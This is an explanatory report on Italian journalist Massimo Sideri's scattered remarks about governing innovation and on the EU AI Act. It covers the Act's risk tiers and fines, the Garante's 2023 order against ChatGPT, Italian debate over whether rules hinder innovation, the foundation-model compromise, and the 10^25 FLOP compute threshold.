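# Massimo Sideri on the EU AI Act and European technology regulation

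## Massimo Sideri and the making of the AI Act

Massimo Sideri is an Italian journalist who writes about innovation, science and economics for the Milan daily *Corriere della Sera*. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Over roughly the same years, Sideri moved from writing about Italy's forgotten inventors to writing books about artificial intelligence.

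### Career and books

Sideri has been at the *Corriere* since 2000, according to The Future of Science's *Massimo Sideri*, a conference biography. It lists media, technology, computer crime and artificial intelligence among his subjects, and credits him with a weekly column on labour and another on innovation. Taobuk's *Massimo Sideri*, a profile from the Taormina book festival, confirms that he founded *Corriere Innovazione*, the newspaper's innovation monthly, and directed it for five years. By September 2019 he was also directing an innovation festival in Padua and teaching at the University of Trento.

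He later taught the history of innovation at Luiss University in Rome. The author note on The Portobello Bookshop's page for his 2024 book, *The Grammar of Innovation*, describes him as Adjunct Professor of Socio-Economic History of Innovation at Luiss, a correspondent and columnist for the *Corriere*, and the former editor-in-chief of the monthly. No 2026 biography was found to confirm that he still holds these posts. None of them is a legal or engineering job, which is relevant when considering his views on a technical statute.

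Sideri's early books on technology dealt with the internet. He wrote *Banda stretta* (2011) with Francesco Caio. The title means "narrowband", a play on the Italian for broadband, and suggests a complaint about Italy's connections. *Tecnologismi* (2013) treats social networks as a medicine, and its subtitle includes the phrase "dosage and precautions". He used the same metaphor in 2019 when asked what he disliked, naming the obsession with technology but adding that technology was fine in the right doses.

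That answer comes from ADESSO's *Intervista a Massimo Sideri* (2019), an interview mostly about his book *La sindrome di Eustachio*. In the book, named after the anatomist of the ear's Eustachian tubes, Sideri argues that Italians have gone deaf to their own inventors. His examples include the modern pencil, the pocket book and Torricelli's discovery of the vacuum. He also counts two pieces of law, copyright and the legal protection of patents, among Italy's forgotten inventions.

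Sideri told ADESSO that others made the money from Italian inventions because Italian scientists and entrepreneurs live in separate silos. An Italian couple, the Bernacottis, invented the modern pencil, but French and German firms built the industry and the brands. He called this failure to turn science into growth and jobs Italy's biggest problem at the time. His explanation was cultural and did not mention regulation. But the interview appeared 19 months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and nobody asked him about regulation, so the omission is weak evidence of his views on it.

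Sideri's books most relevant to artificial intelligence are those he wrote with Andrea Prencipe, a professor of organisation and innovation who was then rector of Luiss. They had worked together since at least September 2020, when Cruciani (2020), in *«lezioni italiane» di Italo Calvino*, announced their piece on speed and slowness in *Corriere Innovazione*. Their model was a set of lectures that the novelist Italo Calvino wrote shortly before his death, on qualities such as lightness, rapidity and exactness. Prencipe and Sideri pair each quality with its opposite and use the pairs to think about technological change.

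In *L'innovatore rampante* (2022), Prencipe and Sideri argue that innovation is a constant tension between opposites, such as destruction and creation, and that this tension makes it productive. In *Il visconte cibernetico* (2023), they apply the same method to artificial intelligence, asking whether AI enriches humanity or threatens its existence, and whether it makes knowledge easier to reach or devalues it. According to the catalogue description, they answer that these opposites coexist and that people must understand both sides to manage their own future.

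The English-language volume, Prencipe and Sideri's *The Grammar of Innovation* (2024), sets out the same "Calvino Method" for scholars, with cases from the history of technology and corporate strategy. Its opening chapter, Prencipe and Sideri's *The Calvino's Method as Grammar of Innovation* (2024), defines innovation as change that generates value, which may be financial, social or educational. The most recent of the four, Prencipe and Sideri's *Il cavaliere artificiale* (2025), compares artificial intelligence with Calvino's nonexistent knight, an empty suit of armour that acts in the world. They argue that AI has no physical body, yet algorithms shape what people read and automation transforms whole industries.

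Little of this commits Sideri to a view of the AI Act. The catalogue descriptions of the four books mention neither the Act nor regulation, and a method of holding opposites together does not by itself determine whether to support a statute. In La Voce di New York's (2025) coverage of *The Grammar of Innovation*, Prencipe said that supply cannot always come before demand without losing touch with what people need. That comes close to a position on technology policy, but sharing a book with Prencipe does not commit Sideri to it.

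### How the Act works

The European Commission's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a set of questions and answers dated 1 August 2024, gives two reasons for legislating. The first is that some AI systems endanger people's safety or fundamental rights. The second concerns the single market. If each member state wrote its own rules, companies would face a different law in each country, and legal uncertainty would slow the adoption of AI.

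The Act takes a risk-based approach, with four levels of risk and stricter duties for uses of AI that could do more harm.

| Level of risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring people on their social behaviour | Ban |
| High | Software that filters job applications | Checks before sale and duties afterwards |
| Transparency | A chatbot | Users must know they are dealing with a machine |
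| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties |

Most systems fall into the bottom row. The top row is short, and its most contested entry is live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act bans this but lets member states make exceptions, for instance to search for a kidnapping victim, prevent a terrorist attack or pursue any of 16 serious crimes. Police then need permission from a judge or an independent authority, which in an emergency may follow within 24 hours. The European Commission justifies the caution on the grounds that even a 0.1% error rate matters when the crowd is large. In a railway station with 100,000 passengers a day, this would mean about 100 mistakes daily, some of which could put an innocent person under suspicion.

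A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its intended use appears on a list covering eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit and migration. Both tests depend on the system's purpose, so the same statistical technique can be high-risk when a bank uses it to judge a loan applicant and minimal-risk when a shop uses it to sort its stock.

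Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The Act leaves much of the practical detail to technical standards, which the Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. In August 2024 the standards did not yet exist, and the Commission expected them by the end of April 2025.

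The duties apply to providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it in their work. In the European Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that buys it is a deployer. Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that assess creditworthiness, must also study the system's likely effect on fundamental rights. A company outside the EU, in California for example, must comply if it places its system on the EU market or if the system's use affects people in the Union. The Act exempts research and prototyping before a product reaches the market, and systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

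Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. (The Commission's answers of August 2024 give 1.5%, the figure in the December 2023 political deal, but the adopted Act has 1%.) The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A group with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €700 million for a banned practice, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000.

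### From the proposal to the law, by way of ChatGPT

The Commission sent its April 2021 proposal to the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit. Both had to agree on the text. In this process, each body first settles its own position, and then the two negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues.

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose. That works well for a CV filter but badly for a foundation model, which can draft a poem or rank job applicants even if its developer intended neither.

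On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a foundation model, and millions of people were soon using it. The release largely forced legislators to address such models, though the problem was already known in Brussels. The Council adopted its position only days later, and its text, drafted over the preceding months, already contained a provision on "general purpose" AI. ChatGPT made the problem more urgent, because a law on artificial intelligence that barely covered the most famous AI product in the world would have been hard to defend, especially after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted the chatbot in spring 2023.

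The case for new rules was substantive as well as political. Under the original scheme, a small company that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would carry the duties for a high-risk system. But it did not train the model, and it may not know what data went into it or how it fails. The European Commission later defended the final text on these grounds, saying that whoever builds on a general model needs enough information from its developer to make the finished system safe and lawful. Also, if hundreds of applications are built on one model, a harmful bias in it can turn up in all of them, and inspecting the applications one at a time is a poor way to find the cause.

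Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, included duties for the developers of foundation models. The trilogue ended in a political agreement in December 2023, after governments disagreed over how far those duties should go. In the European Commission's *La Commissione accoglie con favore l'accordo politico sulla legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, President Ursula von der Leyen called it a historic moment and said that concentrating on identifiable risks would promote responsible innovation in Europe.

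The final text mostly replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Developers of these models must give information to the companies that build on them and have a policy for respecting copyright in training. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's label for large-scale risks from the most capable models, must also assess and reduce those risks, test the models, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

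The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. This threshold is an odd fit with the rest of the law, which classifies systems by their purpose rather than by the computing used to make them. The European Commission defends the threshold as an indicator of capability but concedes that the abilities of models above it are not yet well understood. It can change the number as technology changes, and it can designate models on other grounds, such as how many people use them. The threshold is therefore best read as a provisional way to sort models, and crossing it does not show that a model is dangerous.

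Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost nothing changed for companies that day because the obligations were to take effect in stages. Under the original schedule, the bans were due to apply from 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and most of the remainder from 2 August 2026, with another year for high-risk systems inside regulated products. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package to simplify EU digital law, later reopened parts of this schedule.

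Supervision is also split between national authorities, which police AI systems, and the Commission, which polices general-purpose models through a new AI Office. The Act relies heavily on a code of practice for these models. The AI Office invited developers, civil society groups and academics to help write the code. Developers can demonstrate compliance using the code or by other means.

The European Commission also responded to the concern that the law would slow innovation. It argued that users who trust AI will buy more of it, and that one set of rules opens a larger market than 27 would. The extra demand was a forecast as of August 2024. The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new systems under supervision for a limited time. It also permits tests of high-risk systems in real conditions for six months, renewable once. Testers need an approved plan and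 the informed consent of the people involved. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, approval is automatic by default.

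## What Sideri has written about rules and innovation

Very little of what Sideri has written about regulation is available to check. One remark about Italy's restriction of ChatGPT is available only as a quotation in another author's text, and an interview from his years at *Corriere Innovazione* contains a few sentences on governing innovation. No signed column by him was found on the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the political agreement of December 2023 or the Act's adoption in 2024.

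### The Garante's order against ChatGPT

The Garante restricted ChatGPT under the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, not under the AI Act, which was still a draft. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days later it issued an urgent order against OpenAI.

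Univr Magazine, published by the University of Verona, lists four grounds for the order and five GDPR articles that OpenAI had breached. The first ground was that OpenAI did not properly tell users what data it collected from them. The second, which La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023) emphasized more, was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its algorithms. The other two were that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

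The second ground was the most serious. Under the GDPR, a company needs a recognised justification, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to process personal data. People whose names appear on web pages used for training have not given consent, and may never have used ChatGPT. A company can add a missing privacy notice in a few days, but it cannot easily remove one person's data from a model it has already trained.

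The jurist Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, objected to calling the order a ban, as most people did. She pointed out that the Garante had provisionally limited the processing of personal data of people in Italy and had not blocked the service. OpenAI itself then switched ChatGPT off for Italian users on the evening of 31 March and began refunding subscribers, as VareseNews' *ChatGPT e privacy* (2023) reported the next morning. Azzollini's distinction is legally correct, but it made little practical difference because a chatbot that may not process its users' data cannot do much for them.

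Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records a meeting with OpenAI's leadership on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked the authority to revoke the limit. The Garante agreed to reconsider because OpenAI said it was willing to take concrete measures for users and for the people whose data had been used in training. Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the authority's offer to suspend the limit if OpenAI adopted the required measures by 30 April. OpenAI reopened the service in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after closing it.

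The inquiry went on for another year and a half, until the decision of 2 November 2024. The Garante published the decision that December, along with a €15 million fine. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### "Chiudere la saracinesca"

Sideri remarked that one cannot *chiudere la saracinesca* (pull down the shop shutter) on innovation. His original column could not be found, so its date, his reasons and any historical example he used are unknown.

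The phrase could be a prediction that bans on a technology like this do not work, or a criticism of the Garante for trying one. The four-week Italian restriction gives the prediction some support, since anyone in Milan with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, could keep using ChatGPT. The criticism is less convincing, because the Garante had asked for specific changes and let the service return once OpenAI made them. Without the column, there is no way to tell whether Sideri accepted a temporary suspension as a means of getting those changes.

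Giusella Finocchiaro, a professor of internet law at the University of Bologna, quotes the remark with approval in a text where she also calls for EU-level rules, so she did not read it as an argument against regulation itself.

The ChatGPT case also shows why someone might oppose a national shutdown and still want European rules. The GDPR is a single law for the whole EU, but national authorities enforce it. Normally the authority in the country of a company's European headquarters takes the lead. OpenAI had no such headquarters in spring 2023, so each authority could act alone, and for four weeks the chatbot was unavailable in Italy but available in France. In April the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, set up a task force to coordinate their work on ChatGPT.

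Univr Magazine drew a different lesson from the same uneven enforcement. Its writer argued that Italy was not hostile to innovation, because the Garante had simply applied European law, and found it more puzzling that other EU countries had not done the same. This view implies that the other countries should enforce the law too, which is also a European solution but would have extended the block to all 27 countries.

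*Intelligenza artificiale e diritti individuali a perimetro ancora incerto*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore on 16 June 2023, two days after the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, extends the argument to the Act. Finocchiaro's law firm reproduces the article on its website, though this does not establish that she wrote it. The article criticises the text for leaving unclear what deployers would have to do and how individuals could seek redress, which leaves companies and citizens equally unsure where they stand. It calls for the trilogue to fix these gaps. It also argues that Europe's "regulatory fever" has to produce real protection for constitutional values and should encourage innovation in the process.

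### Innovation "needs to be governed"

Sideri's most direct statement on the subject is that "innovation needs to be governed". He said it before ChatGPT existed, in an undated interview with the online magazine Morning Future. The interview is probably from 2018 or 2019, since he was then chief editor of *Corriere Innovazione* and *La sindrome di Eustachio* was already in print. Asked to define innovation, he said that no definition had ever satisfied him and quoted a saying he attributed to Nicholas Negroponte, the American technologist: citizens do not want innovation from their state, employees from their company, or families from their children. Sideri took this to mean that innovation is change, and that people find the status quo reassuring. He said that change has advantages and drawbacks, and that innovation needs to be governed because the key is to find a balance between them.

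So Sideri held, some years before the shutter remark, that innovation needs governing. The two statements are compatible, since a person can oppose stopping a technology and still want it governed. He did not say who should govern innovation or whether he had legislation in mind. His proposal concerned journalism and is compatible with almost any law. He argued that people fear what they do not understand, and that journalists should explain innovation as the television presenter Piero Angela explained science in the 1970s and 1980s.

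The first of his two historical examples was fire, which he thought may have changed the world even more than the internet. He used it to attack what he called a "misconception squared", the belief that innovation means technology and technology means computers. If he is right, societies have always lived with disruptive technologies, and artificial intelligence is a recent one. The example does not help much in deciding how strict the rules for a particular technology should be.

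The second was *The Grapes of Wrath*, John Steinbeck's novel of the Great Depression. Sideri described it as the story of families who flocked to the big cities, though Steinbeck's family leaves Oklahoma for the farms of California. Sideri argued that Americans in the 1960s and 1970s were generally better off than in the hard years of the novel, even though the transformation had destroyed old jobs while creating new professions. For this reason, he was "reasonably hopeful" about the future.

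This argument for optimism has a gap, because the people who were better off in the 1960s were often not the people who had lost their farms in the 1930s. A gain that takes thirty years does little for a fifty-year-old worker. The United States also introduced Social Security, a federal minimum wage and legal protection for trade unions in those decades, so the example fits the claim that change needs to be governed at least as well as the claim that it turns out fine by itself. Sideri did not draw that connection in the interview.

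In a 2019 interview with ADESSO, Sideri said he suspected that a certain reticence towards science was behind Italy's difficulties, and gave as an example the "surreal" Italian debates on whether vaccines are useful. He described Italian science as very strong, citing the country's rank as the world's sixth-largest exporter of robots and Claudio Bordignon's 1992 experiment on human blood stem cells, an early step towards gene therapy. He saw the large number of Italians doing high-level work abroad as a sign of problems at home. He advised young inventors not to be afraid of talking to business people. His list of forgotten Italian inventions includes copyright and patent law, which suggests he does not see law as inherently opposed to innovation.

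In the interviews, Sideri makes only scattered remarks about the United States and China, and he does not compare their rules with Europe's. He told Morning Future that Americans are exceptionally good at self-promotion, perhaps better than they are at innovation. He was not fully convinced by the myth around any of the big Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, although he found Jeff Bezos of Amazon extraordinarily intelligent. He was more interested in scientists about to start companies, preferably Italian ones. He recommended one contemporary thinker, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who then ran the Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford. China comes up only in ADESSO, as the country everyone credits with spaghetti, gunpowder and paper.

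Searches found no statement by Sideri on regulating foundation models and no text from 2025 or 2026 that would show whether his view of regulation has changed.

### Columns that are not his

Other people wrote several *Corriere* articles from these years whose arguments could easily be credited to Sideri. On 14 December 2021, eight months after the Commission's proposal, the paper ran a commentary by Gustavo Ghidini and Daniele Manca, *Intelligenza artificiale: dubbi (e rischi) in Europa* (2021). It opens with Nicolas Chaillan, who had resigned as the Pentagon's software chief, saying that the United States had already lost the AI race to China. According to the standfirst, a European Union more used to regulating than to acting should at least regulate well.

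The article closest to the shutter remark is *Intelligenza artificiale possiamo essere protagonisti* (de Bortoli, 2023), a column on the Garante's order in the paper's economic supplement of 24 April 2023. Ferruccio de Bortoli, a former editor of the *Corriere*, wrote that whoever stops innovation will end up having to endure it, while whoever embraces it will manage to regulate its harmful effects. He worried that the order, together with the government's campaign against cultured meat, had given foreign investors the false impression that Italy is anti-scientific. He also reported that the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, defended the order by citing OpenAI's failure to inform users and the need to protect minors. De Bortoli called the second reason understandable.

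*Non dobbiamo avere paura dell'intelligenza (artificiale)*, published in Corriere della Sera on 4 June 2023, carries the names of Manca and Gianmario Verona, a former rector of Bocconi University in Milan, but not Sideri's. It praises Europe for pursuing "dynamic" regulation based on guardrails and argues that it would be odd to fear something humans made themselves. It also uses fire as an example, as Sideri had done in his interview, but the example is common in writing about technology, so the overlap proves nothing about authorship.

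### The Hermes Center study

*La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026) covers 563 articles on AI in the print editions of four national dailies between 1 May and 15 August 2024. The Hermes Center, an Italian digital-rights organisation, published the study in July 2026. The *Corriere* accounts for 200 of the articles, all from the nine weeks between 1 May and 3 July, or about three a day. The conservative daily *Il Giornale* accounts for 97 over the full period.

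For each article, Carrer and Chiusi recorded the date, page, section, format, headline, byline, and the companies and institutions mentioned. They also wrote a short summary identifying its dominant frame, the angle from which it presents AI, such as productivity, regulation or surveillance. Much of this depends on the coders' judgement, and the researchers work for or alongside an organisation that campaigns on digital rights, so their counts are more reliable than their descriptions of the coverage.

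The counts show that the *Corriere* treats AI mainly as an economic story. The economics pages carried 38% of the items, compared with 24.5% for general news and 21.5% for culture and entertainment. The most frequently mentioned companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. The keywords "rules" and "regulation" appeared 22 times in total, but "AI Act" appeared only seven times, in weeks when the Council was giving the law its final approval.

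Carrer and Chiusi read the *Corriere* as wanting AI regulated, but with soft and preferably global rules. The *Corriere* gave more attention to voluntary schemes than to the Act's bans and high-risk duties. These schemes included a certification mark that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni proposed at the G7 summit, the Vatican's work on the ethics of algorithms, and 152 pages of guidelines from Assolombarda, the Milan-area employers' association. Emma Marcegaglia, a former president of the employers' federation Confindustria, told the paper that regulation should be limited to what was strictly necessary.

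The coverage also usually presented benefits as concrete facts, often on the word of the company selling the product, and risks as distant or philosophical possibilities. Of the 200 items, one dealt with the failings of emotion-recognition systems, and none examined the use of AI by police or at borders. These are among the uses the Act restricts most tightly. Someone who relied on the print edition that spring would have read that rules were needed, but would have struggled to see what the Act's rules were for.

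This may not reflect the newspaper's own opinion, since only about one item in ten was an editorial or comment piece, and many of the quotations in the study come from executives and politicians the newspaper interviewed. Carrer and Chiusi also describe their study period as following the Act's entry into force, but the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, four weeks after their *Corriere* sample ends.

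Neither the study's summary nor its analysis of how the *Corriere* presents regulation mentions Sideri. The sample excludes the website and the supplements, where an innovation columnist may well publish, so this is not evidence that he wrote nothing about regulation. The researchers recorded bylines, so their data could show how many of the 200 items he wrote.

The study does show that the shutter remark was ordinary in its setting. Urbano Cairo, who owns the *Corriere*, said in its pages that technology and progress cannot be stopped. Verona wrote in a 2024 editorial that the wave of AI was irreversible, then asked for faster, fairer regulation that was not excessively invasive. People who agree that innovation cannot be stopped can still disagree about almost every article of the AI Act, so the remark alone doesn't show whether Sideri supports or opposes the law.

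## Do European rules hold back innovation?

Other Italian commentators wrote about the AI Act in far more detail than Sideri did. They disagreed over whether European rules caused Europe to lose ground to the United States and China. European governments and the Parliament also disagreed over how to regulate foundation models.

### The highway code

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the Act with the highway code in *Intelligenza artificiale. L'AI Act dell'Unione europea è una cintura di sicurezza*. He was writing in the Catholic daily *Avvenire* two days after Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. He argued that when people built machines faster than themselves, they wrote a highway code to prevent deaths, and it did not destroy the car market. Guardrails, driving licences and number plates, he wrote, left drivers free to go where they liked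 at less risk.

The comparison rests on a claim about human dignity, which Benanti treats as a minimum that no society may fall below again. If he is right, a ban on scoring citizens would be worth having even if it slowed Europe's growth somewhat. Evidence about competitiveness is therefore relevant only to the part of his argument about the car market.

Roberto Cingolani, chief executive of the Italian defence and aerospace company Leonardo, had used the same image a month earlier to make the opposite point. He told the Chamber of Deputies on 14 February 2024 that the Act risked writing the highway code before having the cars and the road. Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024) quote him in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA* and explain that Europe has very few companies that make AI, and too little cloud computing, cybersecurity and chip production.

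Europe still needs rules for AI built elsewhere, just as a country that imports all its cars needs traffic rules. Italians were already using American chatbots in early 2024. Cingolani's objection is stronger when it is about the burden on start-ups. If the rules reach a European start-up before it has a product, and a large American company after it has hundreds of millions of users, the same paperwork is a far greater burden for the start-up.

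Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's department for digital policy, made a more economic case for the Act in Lugano on 18 December 2023. According to *Intelligenza artificiale all'europea* (2023), an account of the talk in the Swiss newspaper laRegione, he presented the law mainly as a way to get people to accept AI. Early trains frightened people, who thought that speeds above about twenty kilometres an hour might damage their health. Rules from a body with authority can help the public get over such fears.

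His other example was the web. People hoped it would be a universal library, he said, until some clever young Californians decided to make money from it, and social media algorithms came to favour fake news over good information. Viola concluded that the public interest has to balance the profit motive.

Neither example shows that regulation speeds up adoption. Passengers may have stopped worrying about trains because they rode them and arrived unharmed. The web caused harm in the absence of rules, but it also spread extremely fast. As laRegione's reporter remarked, the EU never managed to regulate it.

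The argument for acting at European level is stronger. A multinational may leave a single country whose rules it dislikes, or threaten to, and OpenAI's four-week withdrawal from Italy in 2023 fits this pattern. But a multinational will usually adapt to the rules of one of the largest markets in the world, which helps explain why American companies spent so much effort lobbying over the Act instead of ignoring it.

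If Viola's trust argument is right, people and companies will adopt AI faster where the law protects them. Nobody can test this yet on the Act's high-risk rules, because they do not apply until December 2027.

### Ambiguity and small firms

Capacci and colleagues, who wrote for the public finance observatory of the Catholic University in Milan, agree that AI needs some kind of regulation but criticize how the Act is drafted. They call it long, tortuous and very hard to interpret, and say it is more like a law that delegates decisions than a regulation that makes them.

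They support this partly by counting words and phrases. The February 2024 text had 88,610 words, three times as many as the EU's general product safety regulation. The phrase "delegated act" appeared 34 times and "implementing act" 39 times, and both refer to rules that the Commission would write later. These counts are weak evidence, because Italy's banking code is longer, at 118,006 words, and a phrase can appear many times in connection with a single decision. They also concede that leaving details for later may be a sensible response to a technology that changes quickly.

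Their example of circular drafting is more convincing. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, then exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, so a listed system is high-risk only if it poses a significant risk. For example, a company's software might put CVs into a standard format before a recruiter reads them. Recruitment is on the list, but reformatting is a narrow task that may not affect who gets the job. The company has to judge for itself whether its software is exempt, and it risks a fine if it is wrong.

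Capacci and colleagues also expected conflicts between authorities. The Act created four bodies at European level and required at least two in each member state, with staff who understand computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety. For instance, the police already check cars on the road, and it was unclear how they would work with the new AI authority on self-driving cars.

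Big technology companies can hire people to deal with all this. Small firms and start-ups often cannot, and Capacci and colleagues thought these firms would suffer unless member states set up efficient regulatory sandboxes. They gave no estimate of the cost in euros. They found nothing in the Act that would prevent a member state from building a good environment for innovation.

In their 2021 *Corriere* commentary, Ghidini and Manca had also asked for better drafting, but for the opposite reason. They thought Europe's habit of regulating could become a strength, as it had with the GDPR, which other countries were trying to copy. They worried that vague exceptions would give governments too much room. The draft allowed live facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack, and they asked whether a government might treat strong political dissent as a terrorist threat. They said the leaders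 of Hungary and Poland handled civil rights too casually, and called for common practices in applying the law across the Union.

They also objected that the 2021 draft banned social scoring only by public authorities. A private employer could have rated workers on their behaviour outside work if they gave informed consent. The final Act answered this objection by extending the ban to private companies, but it kept the after-the-fact permission for police facial recognition that they disliked.

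"Regulate well" can therefore mean clearer duties for companies or fewer ways for the state to avoid the rules. A precise text would serve both aims, but a lighter one would not. The amount of regulation also does not clearly correlate with success in the race Ghidini and Manca described. The first person they cited thought the United States had lost to China, which has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023.

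### What drives exports in AI-intensive industries

*L'Europa regola l'IA, ma la competitività nasce altrove* (Bonfiglioli, 2025) brought data to this argument by summarising research on what makes a country competitive in industries that rely heavily on AI. The underlying study, *Comparative Advantage in AI-Intensive Industries* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2025), uses data on American imports from 68 countries in 79 manufacturing and service industries between 1999 and 2019.

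The economists measured how AI-intensive each industry is by the share of its workers in occupations that need machine learning and data analysis. Computer services, finance, electronic equipment and control instruments scored high. Exports to the United States grew 27% more in these industries than in the others.

They then measured each country's revealed comparative advantage, which is the share of its exports that comes from AI-intensive industries divided by the same share for the world. Anything above 1 counts as an advantage. Ireland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Japan had strong advantages.

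Finally, they looked for national characteristics that go with higher exports in AI-intensive industries in particular. They found four:

- more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics
- wider internet access, which also generates more data
- a larger market, measured by a country's total exports
- fewer restrictions on data flows and digital services

Bonfiglioli concludes that European regulation is necessary to manage risks but affects none of these four factors. This is too strong, because the last factor is itself regulatory, and she goes on to say that Europe's emphasis on restricting data may matter in the industries that depend most on data. Regulation may also affect market size, if the Commission is right that a single AI law enlarges the home market. Her claim holds best for graduates and internet access, which the AI Act does not increase. She writes that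 Italy is short of both and that its companies are small.

The study cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act because its data end in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the law. It also provides little evidence about the GDPR, which had applied for only nineteen months by then. Its regulatory measure covers barriers to digital trade in general, across countries as different as Japan and those of Latin America.

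Even these barriers are only "associated with" lower exports, according to the study's abstract. Bonfiglioli and colleagues control for traditional sources of comparative advantage and test other explanations. They also compare AI-intensive industries with the rest, which helps rule out causes such as bad roads or high taxes that should hurt both. But a country that restricts data may also have little venture capital, for example, which could hurt AI-intensive industries most. They also measure exports rather than innovation, and a country can export a lot of financial services without building an AI model.

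The difference between Ireland and Italy is informative, though. Both countries live under the same EU law, so EU law alone cannot explain why one does so much better than the other. (Ireland's figures flatter it somewhat, since many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.)

*Too much AI regulation?*, a more recent study of companies by the Milan business school SDA Bocconi, also points to data. It reports that limits on data access are the main factor holding back AI adoption, and blames poor coordination between the GDPR, the AI Act and other data laws rather than too much regulation. Google supported the study and would benefit from easier access to data, so the finding needs confirmation from someone with less at stake. Still, the two studies together suggest that Europe's data rules are more likely to be holding back innovation than the AI Act's high-risk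 duties, which no company has yet had to meet.

### Codes of conduct or binding duties

The dispute over foundation models came close to preventing the Act from passing in November 2023. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for such models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards describing each model's capabilities, limits and testing, and a European body could help check them. There would be no penalties at first, but they might follow if developers kept breaking the code.

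The three governments made a serious argument that the Act regulates uses of AI, and a model on its own is not a use. Capacci and colleagues made the same point a few months later, writing that a very large language model can be entirely harmless if it only offers suggestions in ordinary language. France also had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young firms that they hoped would compete with OpenAI. A badly designed rule could have hurt both firms before they earned much money.

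Parliament's negotiators refused to rely on voluntary codes. Under the three governments' plan, a small company building a recruitment tool would still have had binding duties, while the developer of the underlying model would only have promised to share what it knew. Voluntary codes also put careful developers at a disadvantage, because careless competitors can skip the tests that careful ones pay for.

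Parliament had the better argument on the duty to share information, since the company building the tool depends on the developer for it. The governments had better reason to doubt that large models should carry extra duties because of their size, since nobody had shown that size alone makes a model dangerous.

The compromise of December 2023 made the duties binding in two tiers, one for all general-purpose models and a stricter one for those that pose systemic risk. Every developer must document its model, share information, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless their model poses systemic risk.

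The codes were kept in a different form. The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Mistral signed it and Meta refused. Meta still has to meet the same legal duties under the Act and must show by other means that it does, whereas refusing would have had few consequences under the November 2023 proposal.

### The compute threshold

A standard formula gives a rough idea of whether a model crosses the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations:

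operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, produce a prediction, and the other four determine how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has roughly 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore required about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 63% of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year, has roughly 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. That required 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The smaller model would exceed the threshold if Meta trained it on about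 24 trillion tokens.

The threshold is practical because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities are much harder to measure in advance. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

But compute is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes rougher as training methods improve. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the threshold, yet the model performed close to the best of its time. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, but it has to show that the designation is justified.

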